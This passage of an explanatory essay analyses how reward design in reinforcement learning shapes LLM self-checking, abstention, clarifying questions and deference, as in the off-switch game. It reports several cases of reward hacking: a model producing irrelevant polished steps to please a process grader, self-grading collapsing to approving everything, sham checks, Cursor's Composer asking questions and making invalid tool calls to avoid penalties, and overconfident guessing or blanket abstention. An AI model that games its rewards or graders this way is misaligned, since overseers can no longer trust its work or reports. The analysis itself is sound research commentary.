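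The audits came from instructions, not training. The break-even rule predicts that training with even a small penalty for extra steps would have removed them, because they didn't raise the success rate.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce checking, because attempts in which a check catches a mistake succeed more often. If nothing penalizes length, checking needs to correct only a few more answers than it makes wrong for training to reinforce it.

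The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek showed that rule-based rewards could get a pretrained model to reason at length without worked examples to imitate. Re-checking and reflection appeared along with the longer reasoning, which raised the question of whether the reward had taught the model to check its work or had made an existing behavior more frequent.

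In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on copies of one mathematics problem and rewarded only the right final answer. They then counted words such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" in the model's answers to questions from many subjects. These words generally appeared more often than after training on thousands of problems. One problem can hardly teach a general method of checking, so the reward probably strengthened a habit the model already had.

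In the same experiment, re-checking words were a poor measure of useful checks. A number theory problem produced the most of them, but the model trained on it averaged 27.7 percent across subjects, compared with 30.8 percent for the best training problem. An intermediate algebra problem led the model to write the most program code, some of it to validate results. The model could not run code, so these programs could not detect anything. In some mathematics answers, it invented results for the code, such as a "Timed out" error.

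Coding agents are a better test of the prediction because they can run their checks. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 programming tasks by removing working features from open-source software and asking an agent to restore them. They trained the model MiMo-V2.5 with a reward of 1 if hidden tests passed and 0 otherwise, and left out the division by the standard deviation. Each attempt could run to 500 turns, so a few extra test commands would rarely have lowered the reward. The break-even rule predicts that useful checks will become more common under these conditions.

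They did. The average number of different verification commands that the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. The agent also looked around more before its first edit, with 40 read and search calls instead of 27. On tasks from outside the training set, the change in verification varied:

| Benchmark | Verification commands, early | Verification commands, late |
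|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work in a command line) | 2.01 | 2.61 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The measure covers only commands after the last edit, so it leaves out every check that led the agent to change the code, and these are the checks that most clearly caught something. The figures therefore show that the agent confirmed its finished work more often, but not that it found more errors.

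Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 6.6). The checks may not have caused the difference, because an agent that is stuck may never write a test. If they did, training on mean reward would begin to remove the checks once they otherwise lowered the reward by more than about 0.04 per attempt.

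Rewarding correct results increases the number of checks more than it improves their quality. Mohsin and colleagues trained their model to fix bugs, rewarding only correct fixes, and the share of bugs it fixed on the first attempt rose from 35.2 to 39.6 percent. Its tests became only slightly more reliable. Of the fixes that passed them, 26.8 percent were correct before training and 28.5 percent after. The tests improved somewhat more when measured on the same set of fixes before and after training, rejecting 78 percent of the wrong ones, up from 73 percent. The break-even rule predicts this kind of weak effect, since a better test affects the reward only when it leads to a better fix.

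### Better answers, worse judgment

A model can get worse at judging its own work while the work improves. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares several ways of training a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Each trained model then judged its own answers in the first four areas. It saw only the final answer in one condition and the full reasoning in the other.

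The table gives average judging scores in percent. The first column of figures, the share of answers that were correct, is a useful baseline because a judge that approved every answer would get the same score. I averaged that column over the same four benchmarks.

| Training | Model's own answers that were correct | Judging final answers | Judging full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.5 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
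| Tasks with tools only | 62.0 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five areas mixed | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Mixed training improved the model's answers considerably and raised its score for judging final answers from 71.8 to 73.9. But if that score is simply the rate of agreement with the correct verdict, this is not much of an improvement. On that reading, the model beat a judge that approves everything by 13 points before training and by only one afterward. When it saw the full reasoning, it scored 15 points lower than such a judge.

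*To Mix or To Merge* attributes failures on instruction-following tasks to reasoning that states a plan to obey the instructions, which leads the judge to overlook mistakes in the answer. Overlooked mistakes can't be the mixed model's main problem, because about 94 percent of its answers followed the instructions. It scored only 27.5 percent when judging those answers with the reasoning in view, so most of its errors must have been rejections of good answers or failures to give a readable verdict.

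Training did not reward any of these models for judging. By the break-even rule, it should therefore put no direct pressure on the skill in either direction, so side effects of other training can strengthen or weaken it. Training on tasks with tools may have helped because the model had to respond to the result of each call before continuing. The comparison can't establish this, since the tool tasks differed from the others in many ways. It also measured judgment only on request, and a model that judges well when asked may still not check its work unprompted.

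### What happens when length has a price

Reasoning models often write thousands of words to solve a simple problem, so developers penalize length or limit the number of tokens. Both measures discourage checking. Whether they remove useful checks should depend on how often those checks catch errors. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a check lowers the reward by 0.02 but fixes 30 percent of wrong answers. On easy problems, where 3 percent of answers are wrong, the check adds an average of 0.009, which is less than the 0.02 it takes away. On hard problems, where 40 percent are wrong, it adds 0.12. Training on mean reward should then remove the check from easy problems and keep it on hard ones, if the model can tell them apart.

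Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, measured both accuracy and the content of the reasoning. Their method cut the average length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens on three mathematics benchmarks, while average accuracy went from 60.7 to 61.9 percent. Another language model then sorted the reasoning on 50 problems into categories:

| Part of the reasoning | Before | After |
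|---|---|---|
| Exploring alternatives | 86.9% | 77.3% |
| Key steps | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Verification and explanation | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Repetition | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The share of verification hardly changed, but the answers were much shorter. If the shares refer to the amount of text, verification fell from about 148 tokens per answer to about 77 on MATH500, the benchmark that supplied the 50 problems. Accuracy on MATH500 only fell from 84.9 to 84.5 percent, so much of the lost verification probably hadn't improved accuracy. This estimate is very uncertain, however, because the sample was only 50 problems and the verification category also includes explanation.

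The penalty's design may explain why it did so little damage. SmartThinker estimates the length at which answers to a given problem are most often correct, and penalizes only correct attempts that are longer than that. The penalty's strength is proportional to the share of attempts that failed, so it is zero when every attempt succeeds.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, four check their work and are longer than the others by the same amount. If all eight are correct, SmartThinker gives every rollout an advantage of zero, whereas an ordinary length penalty with group standardization would give each checking rollout −1. If one unchecked rollout fails, SmartThinker sets the target at the longer length, so there is no penalty and training reinforces the check. If a longer rollout fails instead, the target moves to the shorter length. The method therefore penalizes length mainly where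 it has not helped.

When Hu and colleagues replaced the penalty's adjustable strength with a fixed one, average length fell further, to 3,644 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.5 percent. The calculation predicts this result if a fixed penalty also removes useful reasoning, but Hu and colleagues didn't sort this version's reasoning into categories.

Harsher methods also reduced accuracy. ShorterBetter, which aims for the length of the shortest correct attempt, cut answers on MATH500 from 5,420 to 1,008 tokens, and accuracy fell from 84.9 to 71.0 percent. ThinkPrune trains a model under a token limit, then tightens the limit. As the limit dropped from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 83.3 percent on MATH500 and from 22.5 to 16.7 percent on the much harder problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

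That pattern fits the prediction that shortening the reasoning removes mostly unnecessary steps on easy problems and useful ones on hard problems. However, the drop on AIME is only seven of 120 attempts, and the comparison doesn't measure how many checks disappeared. The models may have lost accuracy because they had no room to finish the solution. SmartThinker provides evidence that a model can do without many of its checks, but the comparisons where accuracy fell don't show that missing checks caused the drop.

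### Paying for visible checks

When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. A process reward scores the steps of the reasoning. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. A language model graded each correct solution as flawed, mostly sound or fully sound, and the training compared these grades only among correct solutions to the same problem.

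The combined reward made explicit checks much more common. On olympiad problems that both models solved, 47.7 percent of the combined-reward model's solutions contained an explicit check, compared with 22.7 percent for the model with only the outcome reward. The combined-reward model also solved more problems, solving 51.3 percent at its best, compared with 46.3 percent for the other model.

The break-even rule predicts more checks if the grader gives higher marks to solutions that show them, because the higher mark works like a bonus b. A separate sample of correct solutions suggests that it did. The grader gave an average grade of 0.88 to solutions with phrases that announced a check and 0.84 to the others. Human graders favored the first group by nearly the same amount, so the grader may have been responding to better reasoning and not just to the phrases.

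Tan and colleagues compared only problems that both models solved, to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the count. As a result, every final answer in the comparison was right. In one example, both models solve an equation and find that x is 9, and the model with the combined reward then substitutes 9 back into the equation. This check could have exposed an error, but it didn't change the answer. The comparison can't show how many checks corrected a wrong answer. Solutions also became longer under the combined reward, which left more room for checks of every kind.

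The process reward worked much less well on its own. Accuracy first rose to 44.0 percent, then stagnated while the answers grew longer. Late in training, it collapsed to 2.4 percent as the grades approached the maximum. Tan and colleagues sampled three attempts by the collapsed model at a hard number theory problem. In all three, the model worked on the problem for a while, then switched to an unrelated exercise about two vectors and solved it neatly. It had learned to produce the well-presented steps that the grader rewarded, even when they were irrelevant to the problem.

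A bonus for checking has the same weakness. Suppose a real check raises the average reward by B through the errors it repairs and has a premium of c. A sham check, such as a sentence announcing that the result has been verified, repairs nothing and has a smaller premium s. If the grader can't tell them apart, both earn the bonus b. The real check adds B − c + b and the sham adds b − s, so training favors the real one only if

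B > c − s

Raising the bonus makes both kinds of check more attractive relative to no check, but doesn't help the real check beat the sham. If 5 percent of results are wrong and a real check leads to a repair in a quarter of those cases, B is 0.0125. With premiums of 0.02 for the real check and 0.001 for the sham, training favors the sham at any bonus above 0.001.

### Paying for detection

A developer can avoid this by rewarding a check for the errors it detects. Mohsin and colleagues made wrong versions of the agent's fix, such as by altering a boundary value or reversing a condition. The agent earned credit for each wrong version its test rejected, and lost credit if the test accepted a wrong fix or rejected a right one. A sham test earns nothing because it rejects no wrong version. The reward for a correct fix was large enough that an attempt with one always outscored an attempt without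 one, however good the tests were.

Four versions of the model, the last three trained from the first, show how much the form of the reward matters:

| Reward | Bugs fixed on the first attempt | Accepted fixes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct fixes only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct fixes and detection | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the assertions that caught errors | 43.0% | 41.7% |

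The median test went from no assertions to eleven and became shorter. The fully trained model's tests rejected 87 percent of the wrong fixes in the fixed set and accepted more of the right ones than before, so the model had not simply become stricter.

The scoring details made a large difference. When a test earned credit for crashing on a wrong version, only 33.0 percent of accepted fixes were correct. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the wrong versions, the figure was 29.5 percent, and the model fixed fewer bugs than when it was rewarded only for correct fixes. The comparison of real and sham checks predicts this result, because without known errors there is little way to distinguish a thorough test from an empty one during training.

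Detection was weaker for unfamiliar errors. The tests rejected 91 percent of wrong versions made in the same ways as in training, but only 74 percent of wrong fixes that other systems had produced naturally. A developer who trains this way has to choose which errors to train on, and the model's checks will be best at finding errors of those kinds.

### When the model grades itself

When a task has no tests or answer key, developers may let the model grade its own attempts. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL* with a seven-billion-parameter model that had to follow detailed instructions. Each task came with a checklist of requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. The model answered the task, judged whether its answer met each requirement, and received a reward equal to the share of requirements it judged satisfied.

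The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to test whether answers follow instructions, fell from 73.9 percent at the start to 55.1 percent after 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse, in which the grader marks nearly every requirement as met, whether or not it is.

A model may judge its own work too leniently for two reasons. It tends to approve the kinds of mistakes it makes, because the same training shaped both its answers and its judgments. The same parameters also produce both, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judgments more lenient, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

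The break-even rule predicts that as the model learns to approve everything, its grading will record fewer and fewer losses, so training will stop favoring checking or any other effort to get the answer right.

In a related run, Dash and colleagues used the original model as a fixed grader, and the trained model scored 73.8 percent after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start. A weak grader was therefore enough to prevent progress, but the collapse occurred when the grader changed along with the model. With stronger separate graders, the score rose to between 84 and 85 percent after 500 steps.

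To stabilize self-grading, Dash and colleagues then trained the model's judgments on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, took several votes on each requirement, and penalized approvals of answers that had failed the overall checklist. The best combination reached 77.0 percent, a modest gain. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedies would have prevented a collapse by step 400.

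The form of the question also affects how much a check can detect. Gupta and Joshi's factor J is the share of the difference between right and wrong results that remains after the grader's errors. For one of the separate graders, J was only 0.14 when it gave a single verdict on a whole answer, and 0.59 when it judged one requirement at a time, which is an easier task. J rose mostly because the grader rejected good work less often. It still accepted 28 percent of the requirements that an answer had failed, so even specific questions leave many errors for another check to find.

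## Abstaining, asking and deferring

A model that can't find the error in its own work can still avoid the loss by declining to answer or handing the decision to a person.

### The confidence an answer needs

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error earns −k. If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is therefore better when

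q > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent, a penalty of 3 at 75 percent and a penalty of 9 at 90 percent. These thresholds follow from the break-even rule, because abstaining avoids an expected loss of k(1 − q) but gives up the credit q that a guess would earn on average.

When errors score the same as abstentions, k is zero and so is the threshold. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining, which always scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

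"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because nearly everyone grades them in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a model that admits uncertainty is at a disadvantage even if nobody wants it to make things up.

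In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent of all questions but also lowered accuracy from 71 to 61 percent. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the safer version lower. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, abstaining would raise the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

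The main objection is that developers have reduced guessing without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also wants benchmarks to credit abstention, but takes this objection seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved their models' abstention through post-training aimed at honesty, while leaderboards kept scoring answers as right or wrong. Ravikumar answers that training models to reason can undo some of that progress, and cites a study in which reasoning training made abstention 24 percent worse on average, though the study compared only two pairs of models.

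Accuracy rankings discourage abstention but don't prevent it, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. OpenAI's older o4-mini answers almost every question on one test and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy on the test is slightly lower. A developer can penalize errors in training whatever the leaderboards reward. But the threshold still applies to the training reward, and a model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards gains nothing by abstaining.

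### Two rewards, two opposite results

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. One version received the usual right-or-wrong reward. Another received a three-level reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A third used their own method, KARL. The results are percentages of the test questions:

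| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model never abstained, as the threshold predicts. It also became better at answering, so it still made fewer errors than before training. The three-level reward removed about four fifths of the errors, but the model gave fewer correct answers than it had before training.

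A model can give fewer correct answers without being too cautious. Under its training reward, the three-level model averaged 0.23 per question, compared with 0.13 for the right-or-wrong model and 0.26 for KARL. KARL answered 13 percentage points more of the questions than the three-level model, and about 60 percent of those additional answers were correct, which is above the 50 percent threshold. The three-level model was therefore probably declining some questions it should have answered, but this reduced its average reward by only about 0.03.

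For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the result is reversed. The three-level reward raised abstention to 83.0 percent and cut correct answers from 23.0 to 11.9 percent. KARL answered many more questions, but only 43 percent of the additional answers were correct. With a penalty of 1, those answers lowered its score, and the three-level model scored higher (0.07 against 0.02). Gao and colleagues prefer KARL for both models because their score gives more weight to answering.

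The three-level reward failed in one setting. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All rollouts then received the same reward of zero, so the model stopped learning.

### How the abstention trap works

Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups of rollouts that contain only errors and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common type of group that provided any training signal about abstaining. Group standardization removes the scale of reward differences, so abstaining in such a group is reinforced just as strongly whether it earns 1 more than an error or only 0.01 more.

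Only groups of rollouts that contain a correct answer can push the model toward answering. Because all questions share the model's parameters, the model may learn to say "I don't know" in general before it learns which questions it can't answer. As abstentions replace attempts, correct answers stop appearing in the rollouts. Useful checks can also disappear when too few rollouts contain them, but here the shortage of correct answers makes the model more cautious.

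Standardization also changes the confidence that an answer needs. Suppose four of eight rollouts abstain and each of the others is right independently with probability q. Training makes answering more common when q is above these levels:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold under mean reward | Threshold under group standardization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 28% |
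| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 66% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% |

Even a tiny penalty raises the threshold from zero to 25 percent, but a very large one can't raise it above about 75 percent. A developer who sets the penalty at 9 because users need 90 percent confidence would get a model that starts answering at 72 percent confidence.

The three-level reward uses a penalty of 1, which makes the two thresholds equal for any mix of answers and abstentions. A wrong threshold on individual questions therefore can't cause the trap. The more likely cause is that abstention spreads from questions the model can't answer to questions it can.

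KARL avoids the trap by changing the reward from group to group. If any rollout in a group is correct, correct answers get +1, while errors and abstentions both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. In the first stage, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward instead, so that their groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. When Gao and colleagues used the right-or-wrong reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because no rollout contained it.

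KARL has no stated penalty for errors, but its reward implies a threshold for answering. If four other rollouts answer the same question, abstaining earns +1 only when all four are wrong. If each answer has probability q of being correct, answering has the higher average reward when q exceeds (1 − q)⁴, that is, above about 28 percent. Some of KARL's additional answers may therefore come from this lower threshold rather than from escaping the trap.

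### Training with different penalties

Removing the division by the standard deviation should restore the whole range of thresholds. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses a three-level reward with an adjustable penalty for errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles in which the solver has to work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie.

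| Penalty | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstention, easy puzzles | Abstention, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 to 5 | 50–83% | Below 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 91% | Below 1% | About 10% | Over 95% |
| 20 | 95% | None | All | All |

With moderate penalties, the model learned to decline mainly the puzzles it was likely to get wrong. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck abstaining on every puzzle. Around step 80 the model abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10 percent. In some rollouts the model had still answered, which gave training correct answers to reinforce.

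The run with a penalty of 20 never recovered from total abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues also used a penalty of 20 to score the model from the previous run, and it averaged 0.559, while a model that always abstains earns 0. A very high penalty does justify more abstention, but total abstention was a failure of training. It happened without group standardization, so standardization can't be the only cause of the trap.

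The reward's penalty for answers that were badly formatted or ran past 4,096 tokens may also have contributed. It was half the penalty for a wrong answer, so when a wrong answer lost 20, a model that made a long attempt at a hard puzzle risked losing 10 for length alone. A short "I don't know" avoided that risk. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test the two penalties separately.

The method also worked with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 10 reduced them from 11.4 to 2.75 percent and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34 percent. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages about +0.35 points per problem, and the model trained without a penalty averages about −0.25. If wrong answers lose no points, the model trained with the penalty does much worse,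 because it solves only about 63 percent of the problems.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question has a much weaker effect than training on it. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time what the penalty was and allowed them to abstain. Even when the penalty was 100, most abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions and answered more than 10 percent wrongly. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 10 percent wrong averages −9.1 points per question.

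Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Training a model on many stated penalties didn't solve the problem either. In the mathematics experiment, one model was trained with a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between models trained separately at those two penalties.

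### How often models guess

Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know. One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Ravikumar reproduces 2024 results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in which this rate was about 98 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 84 percent for its o1-preview, 51 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

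A low rate doesn't show that a model abstains at the right times, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can also have a high rate while making few errors in total. A score that subtracts a point for each error and gives zero for abstaining accounts for both knowledge and guessing. By that score, Claude 3 Haiku ranked above GPT-4o, although it answered only 5 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38 percent. All eight models in the comparison scored below zero. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same penalty in a newer factual test, AA-Omniscience, on which only three of thirty-six models scored above zero, according to Ravikumar.

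The differences could come from the penalties developers set for errors in training, but could also come from fine-tuning examples, the choice of training questions or the way rewards are combined. The developers haven't published enough for outsiders to tell. It would help to know each model's abstention rates before and after reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues reported for Llama.

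### Asking questions to avoid a penalty

An agent that is unsure can ask a question instead of giving up, and the answer may let it finish the task. But if the reward depends only on what the agent does and not on whether its question was useful, training can teach the agent to ask questions to avoid being graded.

In 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor reported such a case in its model Composer, which it trained partly on real use. Cursor released a version, turned users' responses into rewards and updated the model, as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to people's code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward never penalized code Composer hadn't written.

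Suppose a good edit earns a reward of 1, a bad one −3 and a question 0. An edit with a 70 percent chance of being good then averages −0.2, so training favors asking. Asking helps if the user's reply raises the chance to 95 percent, since the edit that follows averages 0.8. But asking avoids the −0.2 even if the reply doesn't help, and an agent that keeps asking never gets a negative reward.

Left alone, the reward would have made Composer edit less and less. The team noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized it. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new reward, but one natural remedy is to charge for the user's time. If a question that leads nowhere loses c, an edit is better when

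q > (k − c) / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 and a charge of 0.4, the agent should edit at 65 percent confidence instead of 75. It should still ask when it expects the reply to improve the result by more than the charge.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one, so when Composer was likely to fail a task, it could make an invalid call and the failure would not count. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. The remedy for excessive asking has to be more selective because some questions, unlike invalid calls, are useful.

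### When a question helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ask when an important detail is missing. Each model went through 100 simulated office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, the first question came on average 43 percent of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

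For some details, that is too late. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed a detail from the instructions and supplied it at a chosen point. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts:

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
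| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal may spend its first steps building the wrong thing, so clarifying the goal loses most of its usefulness early. An agent that lacks an input, such as the name of a data source, can sometimes find it by looking around. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification past the middle of a task is worse than none. The figures support this for missing inputs, but clarifying the goal late made almost no difference, and on software repairs even a very late reminder of a missing constraint helped (0.68 against 0.56). Some of these averages come from only a few tasks.

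A bonus for asking wouldn't teach a model to ask early, because a late question earns the same bonus. A reward for the finished task would, provided that the training tasks have missing details and a simulated user who can supply them. The break-even rule favors asking early because interrupting the user is about equally disruptive throughout the task, while the loss a question can prevent shrinks as the work proceeds.

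### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models letting a person decide, which differs from asking for information. A robot can take an action, shut itself down or wait for a person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and shutting down is worth 0. A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, which is never less than the value of acting at once or shutting down.

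Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If a person can veto the bad cases first, those cases are worth 0 instead of −3, and the average rises to 0.8. Deferring therefore adds 0.6, the expected loss it averts. It is worthwhile as long as the delay and the use of the person's attention reduce the value by less than 0.6.

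The benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty and on how well the person judges. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring then adds

3(1 − p)(1 − e) − pe

as long as acting at once would be better than doing nothing. The results are:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops helping |
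|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about an action gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval, and it loses something if the person ever makes a mistake. If the robot is 99 percent certain, waiting helps only if the person is wrong less than about 3 percent of the time. If the person approves every request, asking only delays the action, however certain the robot is.

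The argument is a good reason to build agents that are uncertain about what people want, but uncertainty doesn't make such agents safe if their confidence is mistaken. Suppose an agent believes its actions are good 99 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80 percent. It estimates that asking adds 0.03, so it won't ask if an interruption subtracts 0.05, even though asking would actually add 0.60.

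Training on mean reward has an advantage here because a policy gradient responds to the rewards that rollouts actually receive, while the agent in the game reasons from its beliefs. If bad actions occur in 20 percent of training episodes and the grader records the loss, training without standardization reinforces deferring even if the model would express 99 percent confidence. If the grader misses the loss, deferring only adds a delay, and training removes it. A developer who wants a model to accept correction therefore has to include cases where the person has information that the model lacks and the reward reflects that information.

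A simulated person who always approves would teach the model that asking is a waste of time. One who often refuses harmless requests would too, as the error rates in the table imply. TAP taught one model to ask before deleting, and either kind of simulated person could weaken that habit.

### Asking for help when safety multiplies

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but small risks add up when an agent must survive thousands of decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies how a learner can keep the whole sequence safe when it can ask a mentor what to do.

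In this model, the payoff of each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It can't learn by trial and error in the usual way, because a single trial might cause a catastrophe. It can ask the mentor, but should do so as seldom as possible.

Their first result is that, in general, a learner must either keep asking about a fixed share of its decisions forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each decision offers two actions, one safe and one with a 10 percent chance of disaster, and no decision reveals anything about the next. A blind guess carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. To have at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster overall, the learner can guess only twice, whether it faces a thousand decisions or a million, and must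 ask about all the others.

The second result shows when a learner can do better. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and the learner can apply what it is told to similar situations, then the share of decisions on which it asks can shrink toward zero while its safety approaches the mentor's. If the thousand decisions in the example fell into twenty recognizable kinds, twenty questions would be enough, and the same twenty would cover a million decisions. The learner should ask when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before.

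Asking a mentor for help resembles bet-hedging because in both cases outcomes multiply over time, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A plant line whose seeds all germinate every year grows quickly until the first drought, just as an agent that never asks works quickly until its first catastrophe. But a good year can multiply the seeds by four, while no decision can be more than 100 percent safe. Cohen's plants give up average growth to survive droughts, whereas an agent that asks uses the mentor's time but raises its average safety. Asking is therefore not a hedge in the strict sense, unless the burden of the questions outweighs the losses they prevent.

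Variance also matters less here than it does for the seeds. Suppose one agent faces a 1 percent risk in every decision, and another faces either no risk or a 2 percent risk, with equal probability and independently each time. Both have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred decisions. In a growing population, the average can be high even when nearly every line dies out. The chance of surviving can't mislead in this way, because it is itself an average that counts each sequence of decisions as 1 if it avoids catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove matching guarantees for the ordinary sum of the payoffs, which suggests that asking for help is valuable even when payoffs don't multiply.

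A trainer can favor asking for help without a risk-averse rule. Suppose an episode contains a hundred decisions and earns 1 only if none ends in catastrophe. Its mean reward is then the product of each decision's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is what Plaut, Zhu and Russell maximize. Training on mean reward favors asking whenever the questions add more reward by preventing catastrophes than they take away. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner can recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask a mentor from the first decision. A language model has to learn to recognize unfamiliar situations during training, and if catastrophes are too rare to appear in its episodes, asking only lowers its reward.

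## Second attempts, several checkers and varied approaches

A person who reviews an agent's request adds little protection if they miss the same danger the agent missed. The same weakness applies to every kind of redundancy: a backup, a second attempt, a second checker or a different approach helps only if it works when the original fails.

Backups and extra checkers make each task less likely to end badly, so they resemble conservative hedging. Varied approaches resemble diversified hedging, because any one attempt may fail but the attempts are less likely to fail together. Repeating the same approach protects against random slips, but not against a misunderstanding that affects every attempt.

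### What a second checker adds

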